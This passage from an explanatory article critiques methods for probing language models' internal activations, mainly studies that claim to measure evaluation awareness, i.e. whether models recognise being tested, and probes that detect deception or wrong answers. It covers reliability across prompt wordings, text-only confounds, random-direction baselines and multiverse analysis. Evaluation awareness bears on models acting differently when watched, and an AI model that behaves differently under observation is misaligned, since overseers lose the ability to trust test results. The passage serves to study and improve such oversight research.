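A researcher who wrote the first framing would have reported that evaluation awareness grows with model size, while one who wrote the third would have reported that it shrinks. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 and was positive in 21 pairs and negative in 15.

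A correlation over four models is easy to misread. In the third row, the whole fall occurs between the two smallest models, and the three larger models have almost equal scores. If four scores are independent, normally distributed and unrelated to size, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so chance can produce very large correlations, and a wide range of them would prove little by itself.

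Noël therefore checked whether each framing pair gives the same trend on different test prompts. He split the 400 prompts into random halves twenty times and computed each pair's slope (the change in score with the logarithm of model size) on both halves. The slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.776, which corresponds to 0.874 for the full set. Each pair's trend is thus mostly stable across test prompts. But both halves use the same four models, so the check can't separate an effect of size from other peculiarities of those models.

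The directions also changed with the framing. Two directions built from the same framing pair, but with different tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs averaged 0.3749, an angle of 68 degrees. Some of this difference is expected, because averaging over the whole prompt includes the words of the framing. But Noël got a similar figure, 0.3520, when reading only the last token.

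### The reliability formula

Noël next estimated how much of the variation in scores comes from the model, using generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for measurements that depend on the conditions in which they are taken. The models are like students whose essays are marked by several examiners, and the framings are like the examiners. An examiner who is equally strict with everyone changes the marks but not the ranking. If examiners favour different students, the ranking depends on who does the marking.

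Differences between models that held across framings and test items accounted for 0.8% of the variance. As with the variance shares for deception prompts, this figure depends on how widely the researcher varied each factor, and these were four related models under deliberately varied framings. The reliability of a ranking is more informative:

reliability = *σ*²_m / (*σ*²_m + *σ*²_mw/*k* + *σ*²_mi/*n* + *σ*²_res/(*kn*))

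- *σ*²_m is the variance between the models' average scores.
- *σ*²_mw measures how much the differences between models change with the framing.
- *σ*²_mi measures how much those differences change with the test items.
- *σ*²_res is the remaining variance.
- *k* is the number of framing pairs, and *n* is the number of blocks of test items. Noël used four blocks.

A reliability of 1 means that new framings and items would give the same differences between models, and 0 means that the scores give no information about those differences. The formula omits framing effects that raise every model's score equally, because they don't change the ranking.

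Noël found that *σ*²_mw was 13.4 times *σ*²_mi. If *σ*²_m is set to 1, his reported reliabilities imply values of roughly 46 for *σ*²_mw, 3.4 for *σ*²_mi and 31 for *σ*²_res. The table shows the results calculated from these approximate values.

| Framing pairs | Item blocks | Denominator | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 46 + 3.4 + 31 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 + 46 + 0.85 + 7.75 | 0.018 |
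| 1 | Unlimited | 1 + 46 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 + 4.6 + 0.85 + 0.78 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 4 | 1 + 0.46 + 0.85 + 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 1 + 0.85 | 0.54 |

With a single framing pair, adding test items shrinks only the last two terms, while adding framings divides the 46. More items do help once there are many framings, because the limit of 0.54 applies only to four blocks. The calculation also treats the framing pairs as independent, but the 36 actual pairs reuse the same 12 framings. Allowing for this reuse, Noël put the reliability of the full design at 0.257.

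Kendall's W is a simpler check that doesn't require a variance model. It measures how well several rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. Across the 36 framing pairs, W for the rankings of the four models was only 0.066.

Researchers often ask for a reliability of 0.80. On these four models, no number of framings would reach it with four item blocks. Noël estimates that about nine would be enough if the models differed as much as Manek's published scores suggest. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the published differences come from one set of questions and are over four times as large as the differences between scores averaged over framings (0.102 against 0.023).

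Noël later repeated the experiment on two more series of models.

| Series | Models | Range of correlations | Positive | Model's share of variance | Reliability, one framing pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

Every series had both positive and negative correlations, so the main finding does not rest on Qwen2.5 alone. But the size of the problem varied greatly, and the model's share was 16 times as large in OLMo-2 as in Qwen2.5. Most correlations in each series were positive, which is compatible with a modest rise with model size. However, 30 positive results out of 36 are much weaker evidence than they look, because the pairs share framings.

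### Details that papers leave out

Even with the framing fixed, anyone repeating one of these studies has to guess several details. The published descriptions do not say which layers count towards the maximum, whether the average includes the token that marks the start of the text, whether long prompts are cut off, or how the prompt file encodes line breaks. Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis, all consistent with the published description, and added the version as a further factor. It accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single component.

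The reliability was 0.526 with the version held fixed and 0.041 when the result had to hold across versions. So changing the version probably changes which models score higher, as well as shifting all scores together. During the project, a file conversion changed how line breaks were encoded, which altered the tokens and reversed the sign of one of Noël's main results.

All 12 versions are his own, so the 27.5% reflects how much freedom the descriptions allow. Researchers who share code or habits may differ much less in practice.

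### Word counts and content-free directions

Another problem is that the test set's testing and deployment prompts differ in wording. Most of the testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the deployment prompts are requests from real users. Noël trained a classifier on word counts alone, and it separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993 on unseen prompts, compared with 0.515 with shuffled labels. Words such as "choices" and "would" predicted testing, while "write" and "me" predicted deployment.

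The word-count result means that any direction related to the format of the prompts can score well. It doesn't mean that word counts detect evaluation awareness better than the probe, because the word-count classifier was trained on the SAD labels and the probe wasn't. The length and special-character baselines of Nguyen and colleagues were too weak to reveal the effect of format. Devbunova (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, using a dataset that partly separates a prompt's format from its context. Probes trained in the usual way largely followed the format, and they failed on prompts in a different format.

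How high can a direction score if it has nothing to do with testing? To find out, Noël took the yes-or-no questions that Manek had used and randomly reversed some of the answer labels:

*d*(*s*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *sᵢ*(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)

Here *n* is the number of questions, *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the activations for the two answers to question *i*, and each *sᵢ* is randomly +1 or −1. The random signs largely cancel whatever the differences have in common, including any signal of being tested. The rest of the analysis, including the choice of the best layer, stays the same. This adapts the control tasks described earlier to a probe that has no training loop.

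The control works only if the differences vary a lot from question to question. Random signs rarely balance exactly, so a little of the original direction remains, and AUROC doesn't depend on the length of that remainder. The remainder matters little for the released questions, because a single question's direction had a cosine of only 0.138 with the full one. For Noël's own framings, the corresponding cosine was 0.9925, so flipping signs within pairs would leave a direction almost parallel to the original.

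On the released questions, the content-free directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. The comparison covers four Qwen2.5 models. It uses two prompt formats because Manek's code contains both and doesn't record which one produced the published results. For the smallest model, the published score, measured as distance from 0.5, was 0.211. The content-free directions averaged 0.148 in one format and 0.206 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the published score is clearly above this baseline only in the first format. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score of 0.190 was below the baseline in both formats (0.220 and 0.203). No model's published score was at least two standard deviations above its baseline in both formats.

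These baselines are so high because the two classes of prompts differ in many ways, and almost any direction picks up some of the difference. The random directions of Nguyen and colleagues had an average AUROC of only 0.517 because the comparison used one layer instead of the best of many, and because directions that rank the prompts backwards can cancel those that rank them correctly in the average. For example, AUROCs of 0.4 and 0.6 average 0.5, although both are 0.1 away from chance.

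### What survived

Manek's main claim was that the best layer came much earlier in larger models. Noël resampled the test prompts and identified the best layer anew each time. It moved across a median of 26% of a model's layers, and up to 83%. The curves of probe performance by layer are nearly flat at the top, so small changes in the data determine which layer scores highest. The best layer may still shift with model size, but its position in a single analysis is too unstable to show this.

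The meaning of an early peak is also doubtful. The best layers of the two largest Qwen models were layer 1 of 48 and layer 2 of 64. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the test more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt. However, the earliest layers have combined little information from different words. A signal from individual words is a simpler explanation, since word counts separate the classes almost perfectly.

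Picking the best layer does not, however, explain the trend reported by Chaudhary and colleagues. Noël calculated a correlation of 0.600 between their scores and model size. When he subtracted his estimate of how much each score came from picking the best layer, the correlation fell only to 0.561.

He could apply only this correction, because a content-free baseline would have required running all 15 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Nobody knows whether the trend would hold against that baseline. The estimate is also imprecise. For 15 independent models, a correlation of 0.561 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.83, and models from the same family are not fully independent. Even the original correlation of 0.600 would mean that size accounts for 36% of the variation in scores, which is a weak basis for forecasting the awareness of future models.

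Two released score files also appear to have their layers and test items swapped. Noël reports that the sign of a published trend depends on which arrangement is correct, but does not make clear which study the files belong to. He contacted both groups but mentions no reply.

Neither group appears to have published a direct reply by early October 2026, but one of the original researchers has co-written another paper on the subject. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) report that smaller models detect evaluations from the prompt's format, while larger ones often rely on higher-order reasoning. If so, the same probe score could reflect different things in small and large models, which would make a single curve of scores against size hard to interpret.

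### Did the wording cause the disagreement?

Wording is unlikely to explain why the studies by Chaudhary and colleagues and by Manek disagree, because both built their directions from the same 203 questions and tested them on the same 400 prompts. Noël attributes the disagreement to wording, but his experiment shows only that wording can reverse a trend. Different models, or unstated details such as the prompt format, are more likely explanations. In their main analyses, one study used Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, and the other used Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5.

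He also argues that his framings are no more varied than those in real use, because both published correlations fall within his range. But that range, from −0.988 to +0.939, covers 96% of possible correlations, so nearly any result would fall within it. Six framings of each kind, all written for this experiment, cannot show how much wording would vary among independent researchers. The framings also differ in kind from the yes-or-no questions, and nobody has yet tested 36 versions of those.

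The preprint establishes that one framing pair is not enough to rank models or to find a trend with size. Noël leaves open whether models represent being tested.

### What matched pairs solve

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used a construction closer to Noël's. They wrapped the same task in an evaluation framing and a deployment framing, such as a notice that the model is talking to an AI evaluator or to a real user. They derived one direction per layer from sixteen such pairs, read at the last token. The direction is unlikely to reflect topic or length because both prompts in a pair contain the same task. It also does not depend on a yes or a no.

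In all six models, which have 7 to 49 billion parameters, the best layer separated MASK prompts from real user requests with an AUROC above 0.7. However, Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts and requests also differ in topic, style and length. Matching the training pairs does not remove those differences from the test data, and a direction can line up with some of them by accident. Random directions stayed near 0.5 in their control, but the researchers report these scores layer by layer, which does not show how high a random direction would score at its best layer.

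The choice of test set mattered for Nemotron 49B. In its middle layers, with scores averaged over all tokens, the direction had a below-chance AUROC of about 0.3 on MASK, so the orientation that suited mathematics and trivia benchmarks was backwards for MASK. A general signal of being tested should have the same sign on all of these benchmarks.

The design also cannot show how much the wording matters, because it merges the 16 pairs into one direction. Noël matched the tasks too, and his directions still differed widely between framings. Building a separate direction from each of several sets of matched pairs and reporting all the scores would show how much the scores vary.

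Unlike the earlier studies, Heidari and colleagues also compared the probe's scores with what the models wrote. They used a judge model to look for signs that a model thought it was being tested. The probe's scores barely predicted the judge's, with a rank correlation below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. However, the comparison included few positive cases, because the judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of the responses.

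Adding the direction to the activations gave a clearer result. It raised the judge's average score in three of the four models tested this way, by at most about 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. In the fourth, Qwen3-32B, the effect was irregular across layers and many outputs were empty. The direction can therefore affect what some models write about being tested. But the direction came from prompts that openly mention an evaluator, so adding it may work much like mentioning an evaluator in the prompt. The experiment does not show that the models use the same direction to recognise an unannounced test.

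## How to vary the choices and read the outcome

The simplest way to test whether a probing result depends on a choice is to change the choice and repeat the experiment. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answers were correct, varying the layer, tokens, form of the probe and training labels. Their testing framework, ProbeDrift, also varies how much the training data differ from the test data.

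### Probes away from their training data

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on question answering and summarising. Three test datasets have answers of about two words, and three have answers that average between 21 and 54 words. AlignScore, a small language model, rated how well each answer agreed with a reference.

AUROC needs two classes, and these ratings lie on a continuous scale, so Stacey and colleagues use the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). Imagine discarding answers one at a time, starting with the one the probe trusts least, and plotting the average quality of the answers that remain. With *A* as the area under that curve,

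PRR = (*A*_probe − *A*_random) / (*A*_perfect − *A*_random)

A perfect discarding order has a PRR of 1, and a random one has a PRR of 0. Suppose two of four answers are correct, and the probe discards the four in the order wrong, correct, wrong, correct. The share of correct answers among those left is 0.50 at the start, then 0.67, 0.50 and 1.00, which averages 0.667. Discarding both wrong answers first would average 0.792, and discarding at random would average 0.5. The PRR is therefore (0.667 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or 0.57. The same order has an AUROC of 0.75.

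These are the results for Llama on the short-answer datasets. Each probe is a small multilayer network trained on 1,800 examples, with activations averaged over the response as input. The last column uses only the probability that Llama assigned to its own answer, without a probe.

| Training data | Middle layer | Top layer | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
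| Nine other datasets, both tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The gap between the layers is 0.09 when probes are tested on their training dataset, but 0.49 when they are trained on several datasets from a different task. On Gemma, it grows from 0.02 to 0.24. Middle layers also generalized best in most of the other models tested, though later layers did better in Qwen 2.5 3B.

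The negative scores should be read with some caution because the main results come from a single random starting point. On SciQ, one of the three datasets, the top-layer probe trained on a different task scored −0.33 from one start but averaged −0.02 over five. Using that average for SciQ would change the −0.14 in the table to about −0.04, which suggests that the probe performs at chance rather than ranking answers backwards. The middle-layer probe's SciQ score dropped only from 0.35 to 0.29, so it still leads.

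The rows also don't form a clean scale of distance. The middle-layer probe did worse after training on one dataset from the same task, MedQUAD, than after training on several datasets from a different task. MedQUAD contains medical questions and has less variety than a mixture of datasets. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their degrees of shift mix several factors, including variety and answer length.

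On short answers, answer probability beat every probe tested outside its training distribution, except a hybrid method on Llama that was trained on the nine other datasets and scored 0.59. That method uses answer probability as one of its components. Even on its own training dataset, the middle-layer probe beat answer probability only on Llama. On Gemma, the probe scored 0.58 and answer probability scored 0.64. On long answers, answer probability scored −0.01 and −0.10 on the two models, while the middle-layer probe scored 0.32 on its training datasets and at most 0.12 on others.

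### Pooling, probe form and correctness labels

Stacey and colleagues compared designs by changing parts of the middle-layer probe and averaging the results over both models and three datasets, two with short answers and one with long ones.

| Probe | Same dataset | Different task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: multilayer, average over response tokens | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Last response token | 0.57 | 0.09 |
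| One random response token | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Linear, fitted by gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Linear, fitted by an exact formula | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Transformer with two layers | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Probes that average over tokens and probes that read only the last token look equivalent on the training dataset, but on a different task even a random token did better than the last one. When the probes were trained on nine other datasets, the last token did no worse than averaging, judging by the reported means. Averaging therefore showed an advantage only under the larger shift, to a different task.

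The two linear probes can fit exactly the same functions, but on a different task one matched the multilayer probe while the other was close to chance. The difference must come from how the researchers fitted them, so it does not show that linear probes generalise badly. Stacey and colleagues conclude that architecture otherwise matters little. That is true of their results with nine training datasets, but on a different task the two-layer transformer trailed the standard probe by 0.12, not much less than the 0.16 lost by reading the last token.

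How robust a probe looks also depends on how the answers are scored. On short answers, the middle-layer probe for Llama kept 56% of its in-distribution PRR on a different task when AlignScore rated the test answers, and 71% when GPT-5 did. On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with long answers, a probe trained on GPT-5's ratings appeared to work only when GPT-5 also rated the test answers. It scored 0.69 in that case, −0.08 under AlignScore and −0.35 under ROUGE-L.

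One possible reason is that some PubMedQA replies are just "yes" or "no". AlignScore gives these low scores, whereas a judge may accept them if they are right. The study's human check does not show which measure is more accurate here, because it did not include PubMedQA. One of the researchers compared 50 pairs of answers from each of three other datasets.

### A procedure for testing a conclusion

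A researcher who believes that probe A detects deception better than probe B could use the following procedure to test how much that conclusion depends on the experimental setup.

1. State the claim, with its direction, its scope and the smallest difference that would matter. For example, A's AUROC exceeds B's by at least 0.02 on this model's own replies in customer-service conversations.
2. List the options that a reasonable researcher could have taken for each choice. Published studies are a good source. Remove combinations that make no sense, such as reading the last prompt token to separate several replies to the same prompt.
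3. Fix the selection rules before looking at test results. Nested cross-validation can choose the layer, and separate negatives from the intended setting can fix the threshold. If a rule chooses the layer, the rule counts as the option and the individual layers do not.
4. Run every remaining combination on the same examples. This is a crossed design.
5. Rerun the whole pipeline with permuted labels, and train a text-only classifier on the same labels and data splits. If all replies to a prompt share a label, shuffle labels between prompts instead of between replies.
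6. Resample prompts as well as items. Draw prompts at random with replacement, take all their replies along, and recompute every combination on the same draw. If the experiment uses several wordings of an instruction, resample those too, because the reliability formula showed that extra test items cannot make up for too few framings.
7. Report every result, including the combinations in which the claim failed.

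To test whether probe A beats probe B, the researcher can convert each probe's scores to ranks and randomly swap A's ranks with B's, one whole prompt at a time. If the probes are equally good, the swapped data should often show a lead as large as the real one. Permuting the labels does not test this, since both probes may detect a real signal. The resampling in step 6 gives a range for the size of the lead.

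### Why one change at a time can mislead

Running every combination of choices takes more work than changing one choice at a time and resetting it before changing the next, but it can reveal more. In this invented comparison, each entry is A's AUROC minus B's.

| | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| New layer | 0.03 | −0.04 |

A researcher who changes one choice at a time sees 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02, and reports that A stays ahead whichever layer or labels they use. With both changes, B leads. The separate losses were already a warning. The new layer costs A 0.03 and the new labels cost it 0.04, so if the effects simply added up, the result would be −0.01. The further loss of 0.03 is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one choice depends on the other:

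interaction = −0.04 − 0.03 − 0.02 + 0.06 = −0.03

Five choices with two options each give 32 combinations. Changing one choice at a time covers only six of them, the starting point and the five combinations that differ from it in a single choice. If the researcher picked that starting point because A did well there, the checks will mostly cover combinations that favour A.

Real interactions can be much larger. Stacey and colleagues tested every combination of training and test ratings. These are the PRRs for Llama on PubMedQA when the training data also came from PubMedQA.

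| Training ratings | AlignScore test ratings | Judge test ratings |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Judge | −0.08 | 0.69 |

When AlignScore supplies both the training and test ratings, changing only the test ratings lowers the score by 0.03, and changing only the training ratings lowers it by 0.47. If the two losses added up, changing both would give a score of −0.11, but it gives 0.69. Someone who had tried only the single changes would have concluded that AlignScore was the better training signal. The study mostly varied its other design choices one at a time, so it doesn't show whether averaging over tokens has the same advantage at other layers.

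### Four checks that left the labels alone

Varying one choice at a time can also miss a problem if the choice that causes it is never varied. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step of a model's written reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could ignore the altered step, correct it or follow it to a wrong answer. Probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations predicted which of the three would happen with up to 75.3% accuracy.

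The study reports four robustness checks on the probes:

| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| All continuations of a question kept on one side of the data split | Accuracy changed by less than 2 points |
| One of the three token positions removed | Accuracy fell by at most 1.8 points |
| 5,000 examples instead of 2,000 | Accuracy stayed within 3 points |
| More balanced classes | Probes beat guessing the commonest class by 13 to 29 points |

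None of these four checks changed the labels, so all four could have come out just as well with an earlier, faulty version of the labels. That version used a rule that identified corrections by searching for words such as "wait" and "actually". Some of the altered steps contained such words themselves, so the rule could label a continuation according to how the researchers had altered the step. The same kind of probe on the same activations was 99.9% accurate with those labels and 75.0% accurate with labels from a judge model.

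The judge's labels also depend on its instructions. Jia and Mu gave the judge four versions of its instructions for the 15,336 continuations that had not followed the error. The share it classified as ignoring the altered step ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Retraining the probes on the labels from each version and repeating the tests of splits, positions and class balance would show whether the results of those tests depend on the instructions.

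Jia and Mu did use a crossed design for their main claim, which is about the model's behaviour. They tested each of two kinds of alteration on each of two tasks and measured how often the error led Gemma to a wrong answer.

| Alteration | Easy word problems | Hard arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Switching from numbers to text raised the error rate by 2.6 points on the easy task and lowered it by 45.9 points on the hard one. Testing only the easy task would have suggested the wrong direction of effect for the hard one. In a regression on all their data, however, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and only 0.4% to the interaction. Part of the reason is that only 939 of the 28,584 continuations came from the cell with 64.5%. An interaction can therefore account for little of the explained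 variation and still reverse an effect in a small part of the data, so researchers should check the error rate in each cell as well as the shares of variation.

### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Social scientists developed methods for handling many combinations of choices before probing researchers needed them. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen et al. (2016) observed that raw data can yield many different datasets, depending on how researchers clean and classify the data. A multiverse analysis repeats the same statistical test on every reasonable dataset.

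Steegen et al. used the example of a study of 275 women, which had reported that fertility during the menstrual cycle affects religiosity differently in single women and in women with partners (*p* = 0.012). They found five ways to define the fertile days, two ways to estimate the next period, three ways to classify relationships, and two exclusion rules, one with three options and one with two. These make 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, but 60 of them contained incompatible choices. Only 7 of the remaining 120 gave a *p*-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about six on average.

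In a second study with 502 women, 88 of 210 combinations gave significant results. Much of the variation came from one questionnaire option, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. Steegen et al. recommend removing such ambiguity in the next study, which they call deflating the multiverse. A clearer question would have reduced the 120 combinations to 40. Probing researchers can do the same with labels, for instance by using a monitor's purpose to decide how it should treat refusals.

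Preregistration, in which researchers publish their choices before collecting data, stops them from picking a choice because of its result. But it does not show what results the other choices would have given, so it does not replace this analysis.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) add a plot and a joint test in *Specification Curve*. A specification is one complete set of analytic choices. They call it reasonable if it fits the theory, is expected to be statistically valid and does not duplicate another specification. The plot shows the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one below it, so a reader can see which choices tend to go with low or high estimates. For probes, each point could be A's lead over B under one combination of choices.

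One of their examples was a disputed finding that hurricanes with more feminine names cause more deaths. Across 1,728 specifications, estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more. Most had the predicted sign, but by their count only 37 of these were also statistically significant.

The agreement on the sign is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the specifications analyse the same storms. Likewise, if 32 combinations of probing choices use the same 400 replies, one unusual batch can push all 32 results in the same direction.

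The joint test accounts for this overlap. Simonsohn and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the hurricane names, rerunning all 1,728 specifications each time. Shuffling removes any real effect of the names but keeps the links between specifications. The researcher then compares the real curve with the shuffled ones, for instance by counting the significant results in each. The same test works for a probing study if the researcher shuffles the labels and reruns every combination. Steegen et al., by contrast, did not design their method to give a single measure of evidence or a threshold for robustness.

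### Which combinations deserve a place

One objection to both methods is that the outcome depends on which choices the grid includes. Suppose A beats B in all 12 combinations of three layers, two labelling methods and two pooling rules. A critic then adds three very early layers at which both probes perform at chance. A will lead in about half of the 12 new combinations, so its share of wins will fall from 100% to about 75%, even though the evidence at the layers where the probes work hasn't changed.

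Weighting all options equally can distort the result even when every option is reasonable. Suppose A loses at layer 5 but wins at layers 18 to 22. If the grid includes all six layers, A wins at five of them, but if it includes only layers 5 and 20, A wins at one of two. Layers 18 to 22 contain nearly the same information, so counting them as five separate results gives that part of the model too much influence.

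*A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) discusses the pitfalls of multiverse analysis and offers a framework for evaluating analytic decisions. Steegen et al. accept that options are not always interchangeable, and consider variation across a choice uninformative when one option is clearly the most appropriate. Simonsohn and colleagues likewise want to remove the influence of arbitrary decisions and keep that of justified ones. They expect competent researchers to disagree about which specifications are valid, and argue that publishing full specification curves helps show where they disagree.

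Researchers should write down a reason for each option before they see the results. Near-duplicate options should count as one, and a contested option should have its own row in the results instead of being averaged with the others. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) points out that researchers can still shape a grid to suit themselves by leaving out inconvenient options or adding convenient ones, and it proposes collecting the options from many people. For a probing study, even asking two colleagues from other groups to add options would make it harder to shape the grid this way.

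### When a new option changes the question

Changing an experimental choice can alter how a property is measured or which property is measured. AlignScore and a judge model are both meant to measure whether an answer is correct, so when they disagree, at least one is wrong. Labels for false statements and labels for lies mark different properties, so a probe can do well on one and badly on the other without any measurement error. Moving the probe from the finished answer to the last prompt token also changes the task from detecting an error to predicting one.

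One way to decide whether two options belong in the same grid is to write out the conclusion under each. They belong together if the wording stays the same. If it has to change, the study is making two claims, and each should have its own grid, because an average over both would not measure support for either one.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order, negation and translation, then trained new classifiers on the altered statements to test whether true and false remained separable at all. On simple statements, Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC was at least 0.96 before the changes and fell as the text became less probable to the model. It fell with linear probes, multilayer probes and a method that asks the model directly, and similar declines appeared across four model families.

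Stacey and colleagues mainly asked whether an existing probe keeps working on new data. When they trained and tested linear probes on each dataset separately, the probes performed well, so the information was still there but the old probe no longer fitted it. The two studies do not contradict each other, since they also changed the data in different ways. Ordinary questions from another dataset are much less strange than sentences full of typos.

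Some of the decline that Haller and colleagues report may also come from measurement error, because automatic translation or heavy typos can change a statement's meaning and make its original label wrong. Having people check the altered statements would show how much of the decline comes from wrong labels.

### Robust, conditional or artefact

No fixed percentage of successful combinations can make a finding robust, because the percentage depends on the grid. The researcher has to set the standard in advance and consider the pattern of failures along with their number. These criteria fit most probing claims:

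| Verdict | What the results should show |
|---|---|
| Robust | The effect keeps its direction and at least the smallest size that matters across the reasonable options. It exceeds the permuted-label results and any baseline that the claim requires it to beat, and it survives resampling of prompts. |
| Conditional | The effect holds under some identifiable options and fails under others, and the same pattern appears on new prompts or models. |
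| Artefact | The effect disappears when the researcher corrects an error or removes a shortcut, or a control without the claimed property produces an effect of similar size. |
| Undecided | The results vary too much, or the options are too few, to tell the other three apart. |

The 99.9% accuracy of Jia and Mu's first probes was an artefact of a faulty labelling rule. In both of ProbeDrift's main models, the middle layer's advantage was modest on the training dataset and large on a different task. When a result depends on a condition like this, a paper should state the condition in the conclusion itself, as in "middle layers generalise better to new tasks".

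Jia and Mu also report a result whose direction is nearly robust. Models followed altered reasoning to a wrong answer more often on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, than on the academic questions of MMLU. This held for all five kinds of misleading text on Gemma, for the overall rates of two other models, and when people assigned the labels (24% against 15%). The size of the gap was not robust, ranging from 2.7 points on Llama to 18.6 on Gemma.

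Whether a result is an artefact depends on the claim it is used to support. If a text-only classifier matches a probe, the probe may still be a useful detector, but its score no longer supports the claim that the activations reveal more than the words. The undecided category prevents the common mistake of calling a result robust because no combination of choices clearly reverses it. When every combination has a wide range of possible values, the lack of a clear reversal suggests that there is too little data.

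### With a small computing budget

Stacey and colleagues used over 10,000 hours of GPU time, which few groups can match. Most choices in a probing study take far less compute to vary, because one recording of the activations can be reused for every layer, pooling rule, probe form and set of labels. For 400 replies of 100 tokens each, saving all activations of a 32-layer model with 4,096 numbers per vector takes about 10.5 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Saving only the average over each reply takes about 0.1 gigabytes, and also saving the last token's activations doubles that. New prompts and replies take the most compute, so most of the available GPU time should go to them.

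If training all the probes is still too slow, the researcher can run half of the grid. For five choices with two options each, the researcher labels one option of each choice +1 and the other −1, then runs only the 16 combinations whose labels multiply to +1. These runs are enough to estimate the effect of every choice and the interaction of every pair, provided that interactions among three or more choices are negligible. Changing one choice at a time would take six runs but could not estimate any interaction.

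For larger grids, Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random subset of a few thousand specifications, but a smaller sample can give a rough answer. If a claim holds in 90% of a large grid, a random sample of 50 specifications will estimate that share with a standard error of about four percentage points. A sample this small can easily miss a rare reversal, so the researcher should add the specifications that seem least favourable to the claim.

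Stacey and colleagues also offer ProbeDriftLight, a reduced version of their tests with three test datasets and three kinds of training data. Its scores differed from the full version's by up to 0.093 on average, depending on the setting. The reduced version is therefore accurate enough to show the collapse of the top-layer probe, but not to rank two designs whose scores differ by 0.05.

The smallest experiment worth running uses two sets of prompts from different writers, two labelling methods and two layers chosen in advance, which makes eight combinations. It also needs a text-only classifier and 99 reruns with permuted labels, the fewest that allow a *p*-value of 0.01. If the claim fails in one of the eight combinations, the researcher can run further tests there.
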